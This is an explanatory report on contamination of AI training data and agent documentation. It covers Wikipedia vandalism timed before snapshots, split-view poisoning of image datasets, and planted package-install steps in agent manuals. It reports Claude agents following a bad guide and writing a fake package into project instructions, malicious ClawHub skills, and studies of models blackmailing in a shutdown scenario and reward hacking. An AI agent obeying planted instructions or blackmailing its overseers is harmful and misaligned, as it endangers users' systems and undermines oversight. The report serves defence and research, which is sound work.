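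These rare cases can make up most of the bad edits in a training set because they last so long. The number of bad edits live at any moment equals the number made each day multiplied by the average number of days they last. Suppose vandals make 1,000 bad edits a day and editors revert 990 of them after an average of 2.5 hours. About 100 of those are live at any moment. If the other ten each last a year, 3,650 such edits are live at any moment. These long-lived edits are 1% of the bad edits made but 97% of the bad edits in a snapshot. Halving the time editors take to revert the 990 would remove about 50 bad edits from the snapshot, while halving the life of the long-lived edits would remove more than 1,800.

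### Comparisons with expert-written encyclopedias

In December 2005 the journal *Nature* published the best-known comparison of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. Experts reviewed 42 science articles from each without knowing the source. They found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as a misunderstanding of an important concept. *Nature* concluded that Wikipedia's science entries were close to Britannica's in accuracy.

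Britannica called the study fatally flawed. It objected that reviewers had read excerpts and combinations of extracts, some from a youth edition, and that *Nature* hadn't checked the reviewers' claims. It also pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies by *Nature*'s count. *Nature* replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias and that any mistakes by reviewers would have affected both equally.

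Both sides drew broader conclusions than the numbers support. Wikipedia probably did have more small errors in these articles, but four serious errors in each encyclopedia are too few to compare. The true rate in one could be five times the rate in the other and still produce a tie. Later comparisons were also small. The German computing magazine *c't* tested four digital encyclopedias in 2007 and found no more errors in Wikipedia than in its commercial competitors. The historian Roy Rosenzweig compared 25 biographies of Americans in 2006 and found Wikipedia surprisingly accurate on names, dates and events but poor at separating important facts from trivial ones.

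All these studies looked at subjects that a conventional encyclopedia also covers, which tend to be the ones with many readers and editors. The Jar'Edo Wens article could not have appeared in them, because Britannica had no matching entry. Amy Bruckman, a professor who studies online communities, has described Wikipedia as a whole as the most accurate form of information people have ever created, but warned that its short articles can be "total garbage". A developer who trains on a complete snapshot gets both the widely read articles and the obscure ones, and the comparisons offer good evidence only about the widely read ones. Most of the comparisons are also about twenty years old and predate text written by language models.

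### AI-written text and the load on volunteers

Open editing depends on a bad contribution taking about as much effort to make as to remove. Language models make bad contributions much easier to produce. If a chatbot drafts an article in two minutes and an editor needs 30 minutes to check the references, one person can create 15 hours of checking in an hour. The draft also lacks the spelling mistakes and odd tone that used to reveal a careless contributor.

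Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped to write about 5% of 3,000 articles created on English Wikipedia in August 2024. Some covered harmless subjects, while others promoted businesses or political interests. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that two of its staff found more and more signs of AI-generated text in the first half of 2025, such as bold words and bulleted lists in unexpected places. By January 2026 Wiki Education was warning editors against pasting in AI text because the cited sources often didn't support it. To catch this problem, a patroller has to read the source as well as confirm that it exists.

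English Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-generated text in several steps. In August 2025 editors were allowed to nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. During the debate over that change, one reviewer said he was "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". A later guideline barred editors from using AI to write new articles but did not restrict AI text in existing ones. On 20 March 2026 editors accepted a broader policy that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to copyedit one's own writing or translate from another language's Wikipedia. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes the policy and quotes an explanation that editors "were being overwhelmed" by administrative reports about AI-generated text.

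Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. Information Age gives the vote as 40 to 2. A few dozen volunteers therefore set a rule for millions of articles. The German-language Wikipedia adopted a more comprehensive ban with almost two-thirds of participants in favor, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

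Software helps enforce the rules. English Wikipedia added an edit filter for possible AI-written text in December 2025 and another for possible AI-sourced citations in September 2026. Since 24 September 2026, the editing page has also warned people who paste text containing hidden metadata from a major chatbot. These measures should catch people who paste without thinking, which may be most of the problem, but people who remove the signs of AI use can still avoid detection. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a volunteer group that cleans up AI text, called speedy deletion a "band-aid". Articles without obvious signs of AI still go through the ordinary deletion discussion and can stay online for a week while it runs.

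The ban makes Wikipedia more useful to developers as a source of human writing, but it doesn't guarantee that a given article is free of AI text. Snapshots from before March 2026 also contain AI text that the rules allowed at the time.

### When a snapshot keeps what editors removed

Wikipedia's editors concentrate on the pages people read, which makes sense for an encyclopedia, but a snapshot normally includes every article once, however few readers it has. Suppose one bad edit lasts five minutes on an article with 10,000 readers a day, and another lasts a year on an article with one reader a week. About 35 people see the first error and 52 see the second, so the harm to readers is similar. A snapshot taken at a random moment in that year is certain to include the second error but has only about a 1-in-105,000 chance of including the first.

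Copies can prolong an error after the original is corrected. In May 2005, someone added false and defamatory claims to the Wikipedia biography of John Seigenthaler, an American journalist. The claims stayed there for about four months. After an editor replaced the text, two websites that took their content from Wikipedia kept showing the false version for another three weeks. Those sites eventually updated their copies, but a trained model keeps what it learned from a snapshot until someone retrains it.

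Short-lived vandalism becomes a bigger problem if an attacker can time an edit to land just before a snapshot, which Carlini and colleagues called frontrunning. Wikipedia published snapshots on a predictable schedule, so they could estimate the effect of such an attack without making any edits. They compared the schedule with revert times and calculated that about 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would still be live when the snapshot reached the article.

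Of the 35 other language editions examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one. Estimates of exposure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Developers who train models in smaller languages are often the most exposed, because they have little other text and so rely more on Wikipedia.

The team describes its estimates as conservative but doesn't expect anyone to contaminate 6.5% of Wikipedia, since the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. Placing even 250 documents, the number that planted a simple backdoor in the pretraining experiment described earlier, would take almost 4,000 edits at a 6.5% success rate. Volunteers would probably notice a campaign of that size. An attacker who only wanted to change what a model learns about one obscure subject would need far fewer edits.

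Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences and shared them with Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can predict when the snapshot will reach a given page. If the copying takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours to find a bad edit, the share of articles protected is

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

This estimate uses the average that looked too low earlier. A smooth curve fitted to the team's revert times suggests that a bad edit stays live for an average of four or five hours in the first day, which would lower the protection to about 80%. An attacker who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts would lower it further.

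The other defence is to take the snapshot, hold it for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Going by the measured revert times, about half of bad edits are still live after five minutes but only a tenth after a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore leave a fifth as many bad edits in the snapshot, not counting those that nobody ever reverts. The editors have to be trusted because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

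A developer can apply the same idea without Wikimedia changing anything. Wikipedia's edit histories are public, so they can wait a month after the snapshot and then remove or replace every article version that an editor has since reverted. The rest of the snapshot would be a month older when training starts, which rarely matters for an encyclopedia. On articles that use pending changes, the developer should also check whether the snapshot contains the latest version or the last accepted one.

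None of this helps with hoaxes that survive for years. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers could choose articles with little activity or languages with few moderators, or make gradual changes that look valid to a human reader. A developer has to check the text itself for hoaxes and edits like these.

### When a dataset stores only addresses

Some large image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, leaving each user to download the pictures. The people who assembled the list checked what was at those addresses at the time, but website owners can change their pages, and anyone can buy a domain name after it expires. Two developers who use the same list may therefore train on different pictures. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

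They examined ten such datasets and found that someone could take control of at least 0.01% of the images in each for no more than $60 a year. To find out whether anyone would be affected, they bought a few expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, without sending back any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Older datasets contained more expired domains, but people downloaded newer ones more often.

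In a separate test, they altered 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million and trained a model on it. The model mislabeled a chosen image 60% of the time, although the altered images made up only 0.00025% of the data. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already tried this and found none. The search could have missed an attack that left little trace, but it suggests that the weakness had not been widely exploited.

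A checksum, a short string that a program calculates from a file, can detect such a swap because any change to the file changes the string. If the dataset's maintainers publish a checksum for each image, a user can discard any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include checksums, and the team gave the most popular download tool an option to check them.

Strict checking also rejects a lot of good material. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. A user who required a match would lose 62% of the images still online, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. A comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more, but an attacker can design an image to pass it. A match also shows only that the file hasn't changed, so an image that was already bad when the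 maintainers collected it will pass.

### Context Hub: manuals that agents act on

Editors have even less time to correct errors when agents read documentation at run time. If agents fetch a manual ten times an hour, an error fixed within five minutes will usually reach one agent or none, but one that lasts 2.5 hours will reach 25, and one that lasts a week will reach 1,680.

Submissions to Context Hub need a maintainer's approval. According to March 2026 reports on the service, maintainers had merged 58 of 97 closed pull requests (60%). This figure doesn't measure how thoroughly anyone read the submissions or how many of the merged ones contained errors, so it alone doesn't show careless review.

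Shmueli (2026), in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, tested what would happen if a bad manual got through. He wrote two guides, one for Plaid, which connects software to bank accounts, and one for the payment service Stripe. In each, he included a step to install a package that didn't exist. If an attacker later published a package under that name, a developer who followed the guide would run the attacker's code. He also included a step for the agent to add the package to the project's standing instructions, a file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session.

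Shmueli never submitted the guides to the registry. He served them from his own machine to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in isolated test environments. He ran each guide ten times with every combination of three Claude models and four effort levels, for a total of 240 runs. The table combines the results for both guides.

| What the agent did | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the fake package into the project's code or list of required packages | 80 of 80 | 35 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
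| Added it to the standing instructions | 71 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Warned the user about it | 0 of 80 | 38 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

Haiku, the smallest of the three models, followed the bad guide every time and never warned the user. Opus, the largest, never put the package into the code, but in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs it recorded the package in the standing instructions. A later session, perhaps with a weaker model, could then act on that record without opening the bad guide. Some Sonnet runs warned about the package but still wrote it into the project, so a warning is little protection when nobody reads the agent's messages.

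Raising the effort level helped in some cases. On the Plaid guide, Opus warned the user in five of ten runs at the lowest level and in all ten at the highest. Haiku's results didn't improve. Shmueli suggests that Stripe's larger range of add-on software made the fake package more believable, but the guides also differed in structure, so he treats the comparison as an observation only.

The test's most important limit is that Shmueli didn't check whether a maintainer would have merged either guide. He also told the agents to look up the documentation and follow its setup steps, which made them more likely to follow it. He tested only two guides, a small sample however often he repeated the runs. Shmueli develops LAP, a rival to Context Hub that builds its documentation automatically from official specifications and accepts no community contributions. He discloses this and provides the records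 of each run, so others can check his counts. His interest is therefore more a reason for caution about his judgement of Context Hub's design than about the counts.

His criticism of the registry's maintenance is easier to verify. At least three security fixes proposed by contributors, including a way to check that content hadn't changed, sat unreviewed while documentation requests were merged within hours. A detailed vulnerability report, filed on 12 March, had received no public response. Some members of the core team approved their own submissions almost immediately. Under such conditions neither procedure works as intended, because nobody independent checks what goes in and reports of problems don't lead to corrections.

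Shmueli recommends scanning new documents for commands and unknown package names, and asking anyone who claims to speak for a company to prove control of its web domain. The domain check would stop an impostor but wouldn't catch an honest mistake by the company. A registry could also hold each new version for a day before agents receive it, as with the delayed snapshot, though this helps only if someone reads the document in that time.

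Other registries have had similar problems. In February 2026 the security company Noma disclosed ContextCrush, a flaw in Upstash's documentation service, Context7. The service's custom rules feature passed an attacker's text to agents without filtering it. Upstash published a fix on 23 February that closed this route, but any instructions that agents had already copied into a project would have remained there.

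### ClawHub: from open publishing to automatic scanning

ClawHub began with much weaker checks than Context Hub, letting people publish skills first and relying on others to find the bad ones. It distributes skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers (The Hacker News, 2026). The assistant often has access to its owner's files, passwords and accounts.

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and classed 341 of them, or 12%, as malicious. One of its researchers ran the audit with the help of an OpenClaw agent and confirmed each finding himself. Of the 341, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign that used nearly identical methods. These skills were presented as useful tools, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers, and most were designed to get the user or the assistant to install software that steals passwords.

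At that rate, a reviewer who picked 25 skills at random, rather than auditing them all, would have had a 96% chance of including at least one malicious skill. Because the malicious skills were so similar, a reviewer who found one could have searched for the rest.

By 16 February 2026, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on the site, which had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen to just under 8%. Neither figure measures how many people were harmed, since a skill does no damage unless someone installs it. Careless publishing was also common. The Hacker News cites a separate analysis of 3,984 skills that found serious flaws exposing passwords or access keys in 283 of them, or about 7%.

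Reading every skill was no longer realistic. By March ClawHub held the 48,682 skills mentioned earlier, and at 15 minutes each a single reviewer would need more than 12,000 hours, or over six years of full-time work. In February the site therefore turned to automatic scanning by VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub handles each new skill in this order:

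1. It calculates a checksum and looks for a match in VirusTotal's database.
2. If there is no match, it sends the skill to VirusTotal for analysis, partly by an AI model.
3. It approves skills judged benign, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones.
4. It scans every active skill again each day, in case a harmless one has changed.

This check can block a skill, but no person has to read the skill before it passes. OpenClaw's maintainers warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a well-hidden instruction to the assistant might get through. If 8% of the site's 48,682 skills were malicious and scanning caught 95% of those, almost 200 malicious skills would remain available.

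Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the site between February and May 2026 and described five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two installed password-stealing software, and their approach closely resembled the February campaign. A third avoided detection by exploiting a limit on what the scanners would process. Another security company had publicly identified that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May because the report hadn't led to its removal.

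The other two skills were financial schemes. One offered advice on banks and brokers but steered every recommendation through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other drew agents into a plan to inflate the price of a cryptocurrency. A scanner for known malware may miss skills like these, because the harm lies in what they tell the assistant to recommend or buy. To catch them, a reviewer would have to check whose interests the instructions served.

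Five examples are not enough to estimate how often the scanning fails, because Unit 42 searched for skills that had escaped it and its report gives no random sample. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks and now lists Koi's software among its products, so both counts come from companies with a commercial interest. But OpenClaw accepted the findings in practice by deleting all five skills and banning the accounts behind them.

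Deleting a skill from ClawHub doesn't necessarily remove it from computers where people have already installed it. Koi offers a tool that checks installed skills against its list of known malicious ones, but users have to know about it and run it. A registry that records who installed each version could warn those users directly.

The financial-advice skill also shared a weakness with datasets that store only addresses. It fetched its product list from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill. Daily scans of the unchanged package could miss such a change. Unit 42 recommends watching which outside addresses a skill contacts and comparing them with its documentation. On 1 June ClawHub announced that the chip company NVIDIA would help screen skills and document what each one does, which should make this comparison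 easier.

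## Checking texts about AI behaviour and risk

A text about AI systems can misinform a model, as a faulty software manual can, but it may also affect how the model itself behaves. A chat assistant predicts what an AI assistant would say or do next, so if much of its training data shows AI systems lying or seizing power, it may learn to do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means pursuing aims that a system's developers and users don't want.

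If the effect is strong, someone who edits a page about AI risk has to consider future models as well as human readers. Most experiments testing it date from 2026, and their results conflict.

### The alignment pretraining experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, first released in January 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI in the training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected midtraining data.

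To measure misalignment, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action.

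Other language models then wrote documents about AI systems in similar situations. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which the AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents were written as research papers, news stories, lectures, film summaries and so on, and explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. There were almost 15 million documents in total, or 11 billion tokens. The team generated none for the 1,503 textbook questions, to see whether any effect carried over to new situations.

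The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they used a list of blocked terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two models on ordinary text plus one set of synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. All four then went through the same post-training on about two million example conversations and a set of preference labels.

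| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding aligned examples reduced the score far more than removing discussion of AI did, and most of the advantage remained after post-training. When the team also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned examples scored 9% and the ordinary one scored 34%.

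The misaligned examples had a less consistent effect, raising the score slightly on the questions they were based on and not at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them scored better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when models were trained on the misaligned examples only in midtraining or in a short extra stage after it, their scores rose to 67% and 74%, and were still about 45% after post-training.

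Aligned examples also worked when added late. A model trained on them only in the short extra stage, the last 1% of its training before post-training, scored 15% at the end, almost as good as the 13% of the model trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating pretraining. The method also lowered average scores on seven standard tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, and the model trained on aligned examples throughout dropped from 85% to 74% on a test of easy science questions.

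### How far to trust the fall from 45% to 9%

The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% that a model would score by guessing between two options. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the team asked every question with the options in both orders. The ordinary model had the strongest bias of this kind, so part of its score may reflect a failure to weigh the options. This weakens the claim that web text about AI had taught it to misbehave. However, the fall to 9% shows that the aligned examples taught a model which option to choose.

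The ordinary model was also a weak baseline. Tice and colleagues gave the same questions to OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models of similar size, which had their own post-training but had not been trained on the synthetic documents. These models scored 17% and 15%, close to the 13% of the model with aligned examples. Both are more capable than the models in the experiment, so the documents may add less to a model that has had better training in other ways.

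The test offers a single choice between two written actions, whereas an agent at work has to notice for itself that a harmful action is possible. The textbook questions were new to the models, but Claude wrote them in the same format as the others. Because of the expense, the team trained only one model per condition, and its post-training left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use. The team also reports that aligned examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow fine-tuning described earlier.

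### Developers' own results

OpenAI tested the documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and published the results as *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* in March 2026. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one version of the model on 230,000 of the aligned documents, a second on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

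On the original two-option questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the first experiment. That order did not hold in more realistic tests. In conversation, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on all but two tests. The version trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, and the version trained on aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario. When the models worked as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

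Both versions trained on extra documents did at least as well in conversation as the version trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have mattered more than what the AI in them chose to do. It tested only one kind of document, added at one stage of training, and notes that safety training might have strengthened or weakened the effect.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic got better results by training models on different material: documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, and stories about AI characters who behave well. In one test, a fictional company plans to shut the model down, and the model has compromising information about an engineer. Training on the documents and stories together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%,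 although none of the stories was about blackmail. In a separate comparison, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

The same team found that reasons mattered more than examples of correct behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to misbehave lowered misconduct in similar scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

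The findings on stories conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who found little benefit from fiction. They added kind AI companions to classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and they suspect that too much of the text was plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories narrate the character's decisions and inner life, and its models are probably much larger. Either difference could explain the different results. Kutasov and colleagues tested their company's methods with its own tests, and they acknowledge that other developers may not get the same results.

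Differences in later training may explain part of the disagreement between the two companies. Anthropic's later training rewarded the same kind of conduct as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training contradicts the documents in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a trading world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles lead to the same choice.

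When the principles conflicted, the version of the largest model trained on texts about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on texts about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle. With this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having been trained on 190 million tokens about it. In conversation it still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a tester who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

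The documents also had only a partial effect on rules that the fine-tuning examples left out, raising compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model. The setting is artificial and the team mostly trained one model per condition, but the result suggests where a developer should spend reviewers' time. A reviewer who reads 150 of the 8,192 examples at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 164. To recognise it, they have to work out which crew the charter would choose, because the example otherwise looks normal.

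### The dispute over what models should read

If texts about AI can shape a model, developers could remove the ones that show AI behaving badly or add ones that show it behaving well. Proposals to remove material predate these experiments and were made for a different reason. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues that a model should not learn how it works internally or how people plan to detect a misaligned system. The bluntest version of this proposal would exclude whole forums, including LessWrong.

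One objection is that leaving out true accounts of failure makes a model less informed. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing discussion of AI lowered the average score on standard tests by only one point, but those tests cover subjects such as science and arithmetic and would not reveal ignorance about AI failures. Another result modestly supports the objection. On personality questions addressed to an AI, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance, which the team attributes to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

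Filtering also brought little benefit once a developer had added aligned examples. After post-training, the model with both filtering and aligned examples scored 16%, and the model with aligned examples alone scored 13%. Tice and colleagues conclude that the gain from filtering doesn't justify the effort or the risk of losing useful text. They still think developers may need to filter some especially harmful material.

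True reports might still affect a model in unwanted ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers trained models on documents stating that language models often engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. This training increased reward hacking, while training on documents stating the opposite reduced it. An accurate report that reward hacking is common could also increase it, but none of these experiments tested genuine incident reports.

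A third option is to keep bad material and add commentary. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to find harmful documents in a collection of 500 billion tokens. They kept these documents and inserted a comment of about 50 tokens into each one and into an equal amount of harmless text. A language model wrote the comments in the first person, judging the preceding passage against a written constitution. Models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on the commented text resisted attempts to obtain harmful answers better than models trained without the harmful documents. When the comments appeared throughout pretraining, the models also followed the constitution more closely.

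The harmful documents covered many subjects, so the experiment doesn't directly test accounts of AI failures. The benefit also shrank when later training on conversations didn't match the style of the comments. The results on timing differ from those of Tice and colleagues. Comments added only near the end of pretraining helped against attacks but did little to improve the model's choices in moral dilemmas, so it is unclear whether a developer can get the full benefit from a late, relatively cheap addition.

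The other main objection is that a few editors would decide what counts as good conduct. This applies to adding texts as much as to removing them, and perhaps more, since adding appears to work better. The method also works for different values. In the trading experiment, models learned to put profit first about as readily as to follow the charter. At Anthropic, the company decides, and its *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

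Anthropic's constitution is public, so anyone can read it and object. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company released an updated version in January. The synthetic documents that developers generate from such a text are much harder to examine. Reading the 15 million documents from the first experiment would take about 42,000 hours at ten seconds each. Tice and colleagues published theirs, so outsiders can check a sample. Experiments can show whether a method instils a set of values, but they can't settle who should choose them.

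*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the more speculative objection that a capable model might recognise the synthetic documents as fabricated, conclude that its makers had tried to deceive it, and take on a resentful character. The author admits that the evidence is weak. Commenters replied that models are already trained on many kinds of synthetic text, and that developers could tell the model what the documents are for. The author agreed that labelling the documents would take little effort and be worth doing.

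The evidence gives editors little reason to leave out a true account of an AI failure. Removing such accounts definitely takes information away from human readers, and the benefit to models looks small compared with what developers can get by adding material. Mentioning bad behaviour is not necessarily damaging, since in many of the aligned documents in the first experiment the AI considers a harmful option and rejects it. An editor can make the account complete by including the operators' explanation of the failure and what they changed.

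### Seven checks for a safety text

Suppose a contributor sends a reference site this sentence: "Research has proved that reading about dangerous AI makes models misbehave 45% of the time, and that adding positive stories fixes the problem." It cites Tice and colleagues and seems to include both of the paper's best-known findings. A reviewer could check it as follows.

1. Compare each fact with the original. The 45% is a share of two-option test questions, and the model that scored it had read ordinary web text. Originals can also be inconsistent. Baines and colleagues put their 2% of conflicting examples at 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, so a summary should use the number of examples, which is clear.
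2. Find the passage that supports the claim. The paper exists and is about the right subject, but its fictional stories did poorly. Most of its results come from shorter documents about specific high-stakes situations.
3. Date the finding and the last review of the page. In February 2026 an editor could fairly have called the experiment the best evidence available. By October the page would also need OpenAI's results from March and the stress test from September.
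4. State disputed positions in terms their supporters would accept. "Proved" has to go, and the page should give Anthropic's positive results as well as OpenAI's mostly negative ones.
5. Remove detail that would help someone cause harm and that readers don't need. This sentence contains none. A page about a security flaw might explain what the flaw allowed and how to fix it, and leave out a working attack. Tice and colleagues add a concern specific to AI, that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching.
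6. Say whether AI wrote any of the text, which parts, and who checked them. Baines and colleagues do this. Their paper states that AI drafted some sections, mostly appendices, and that the authors reviewed the final drafts.
7. Put a marker string on test material. If the page reproduced the 4,174 questions, a future model could learn the answers in training, and its score would no longer show how it behaves.

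A marker string is a long random code that is unlikely to appear anywhere else. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, made the use of these strings well known. Developers can delete any document that contains the code, and testers can later check whether a model can complete it. If it can, that suggests marked material got into training. The method relies on developers to search for the code and on people who copy the questions to copy the code too. Markers suit test questions but not ordinary explanations, because a developer who respects the marker will discard the whole page.

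Timing can replace a marker in some cases. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so the models could not have read about it during pretraining. This works only while the older models are still worth testing.

The first two checks take most of the time. If an article makes 40 factual claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all correct is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Checking the article at five minutes per claim takes more than three hours, and checking a site with 500 such articles would take about 1,700 hours. Reviewers without that much time can start with numbers, dates, quotations and claims about named people, where mistakes are easiest to confirm and often do the most damage.

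### Who may submit and who approves

Reference works on AI safety differ in what they cover. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. MITRE ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues methods of attacking AI systems, with case studies of real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. AISafety.info answers common questions about the risks of advanced AI. The LessWrong wiki explains ideas discussed on the LessWrong forum. The Longterm Wiki covers similar subjects, but AI wrote most of it.

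| Reference work | Who may submit | Who approves | Closest procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | The database's editors | Expert gate |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone may propose an entry | MITRE's staff | Expert gate |
| AISafety.info | Volunteer and staff writers | The site's editors | Expert gate |
| LessWrong wiki | Registered users of the forum | Nobody in advance; other users correct pages later | Open editing |
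| Longterm Wiki | Mainly its maintainers, using AI | Its maintainers, without a comprehensive fact-check | After-the-fact correction |

Approval means something different on each site. Editors at the AI Incident Database decide whether a report describes an incident within its scope and whether the report belongs with an incident already listed. They don't normally repeat the journalist's investigation, so a false news story could pass. The database describes the harms it lists as alleged. The number of incidents listed also depends on what the press covers. A rise from one year to the next may mean that AI systems did more harm, that more people used them, or that more journalists wrote about them.

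MITRE's staff need specialist knowledge to judge whether an attack is technically possible and how it differs from the methods already in the catalogue. The fifth check is also hardest here, because some of the detail defenders need to recognise an attack would help attackers. Leaving out that detail would protect few people if researchers have already published the method.

The fourth check is harder for AISafety.info. Its writers and editors mostly believe that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, so they may not notice when a summary of a sceptic's argument is factually correct but unfair. A sceptical reviewer would be more likely to notice. Explanation and training have also become closely linked. For example, the site's team helped Tice and colleagues assemble a labelled collection of AI safety literature.

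As on Wikipedia, readers of the LessWrong wiki can correct a mistake as soon as they notice it, but errors on a page that few people visit may remain for years. LessWrong's users are unusually knowledgeable about AI safety and unusually likely to share certain assumptions about it. More readers will therefore find more factual errors, but they may not make the treatment of disputed questions any fairer.

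The Longterm Wiki's maintainers disclose that AI wrote most of the text and warn that nobody has comprehensively checked the facts. This satisfies the sixth check, and readers know to open the sources before they rely on a page. The warning may not reach a model, though, because a program that extracts the main text for a training collection can drop a notice that appears only in a banner or on a separate page. Repeating the notice and the review date within each article would make them more likely to remain in the extracted text.

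Some projects explain who may submit changes but say little about who approves them. AI Alliance's *How to Contribute to the AI Trust and Safety User Guide* (2024) invites anyone to start a discussion, report a problem, send an email or propose a change directly. It lists seven dated versions between May 2024 and November 2025, so a reader can tell how old a statement might be. It doesn't name the people who accept changes or describe what they check, and it notes that member organisations developed much of the content. A contributor correcting a claim about one of those organisations couldn't tell from the page whether that organisation would judge the correction.

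## Screening a collection for deliberate contamination

A pretraining collection holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many for a person to put through the seven checks, so developers screen it with software, usually in several layers. The first layers take little compute and check only a text's source or form. Tests of a text's content or its effect on a model take more compute and usually cover less material. Engineers designed most of the first layers to remove junk, so these layers can miss hostile text, which often doesn't look like junk.

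### Blocklists and duplicate removal

A blocklist is a list of websites that a developer won't take text from. It takes almost no effort to apply and works well against sites that publish a single kind of unwanted material, such as those of the Pravda network. But someone has to identify a site before a developer can block it, and its owners can move to a new address. A blocklist also misses hostile text on a respectable site, such as in a reader's comment.

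Duplicate removal keeps one copy of a text that appears many times. This weakens campaigns that publish the same article on hundreds of sites, because models tend to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, as Llama did with the RT article described earlier. Reworded copies get through, however, and a language model can reword a text at almost no cost. A program that compares only whole pages will also miss a comment repeated under a thousand different articles.

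### How planted comments fared in the filters

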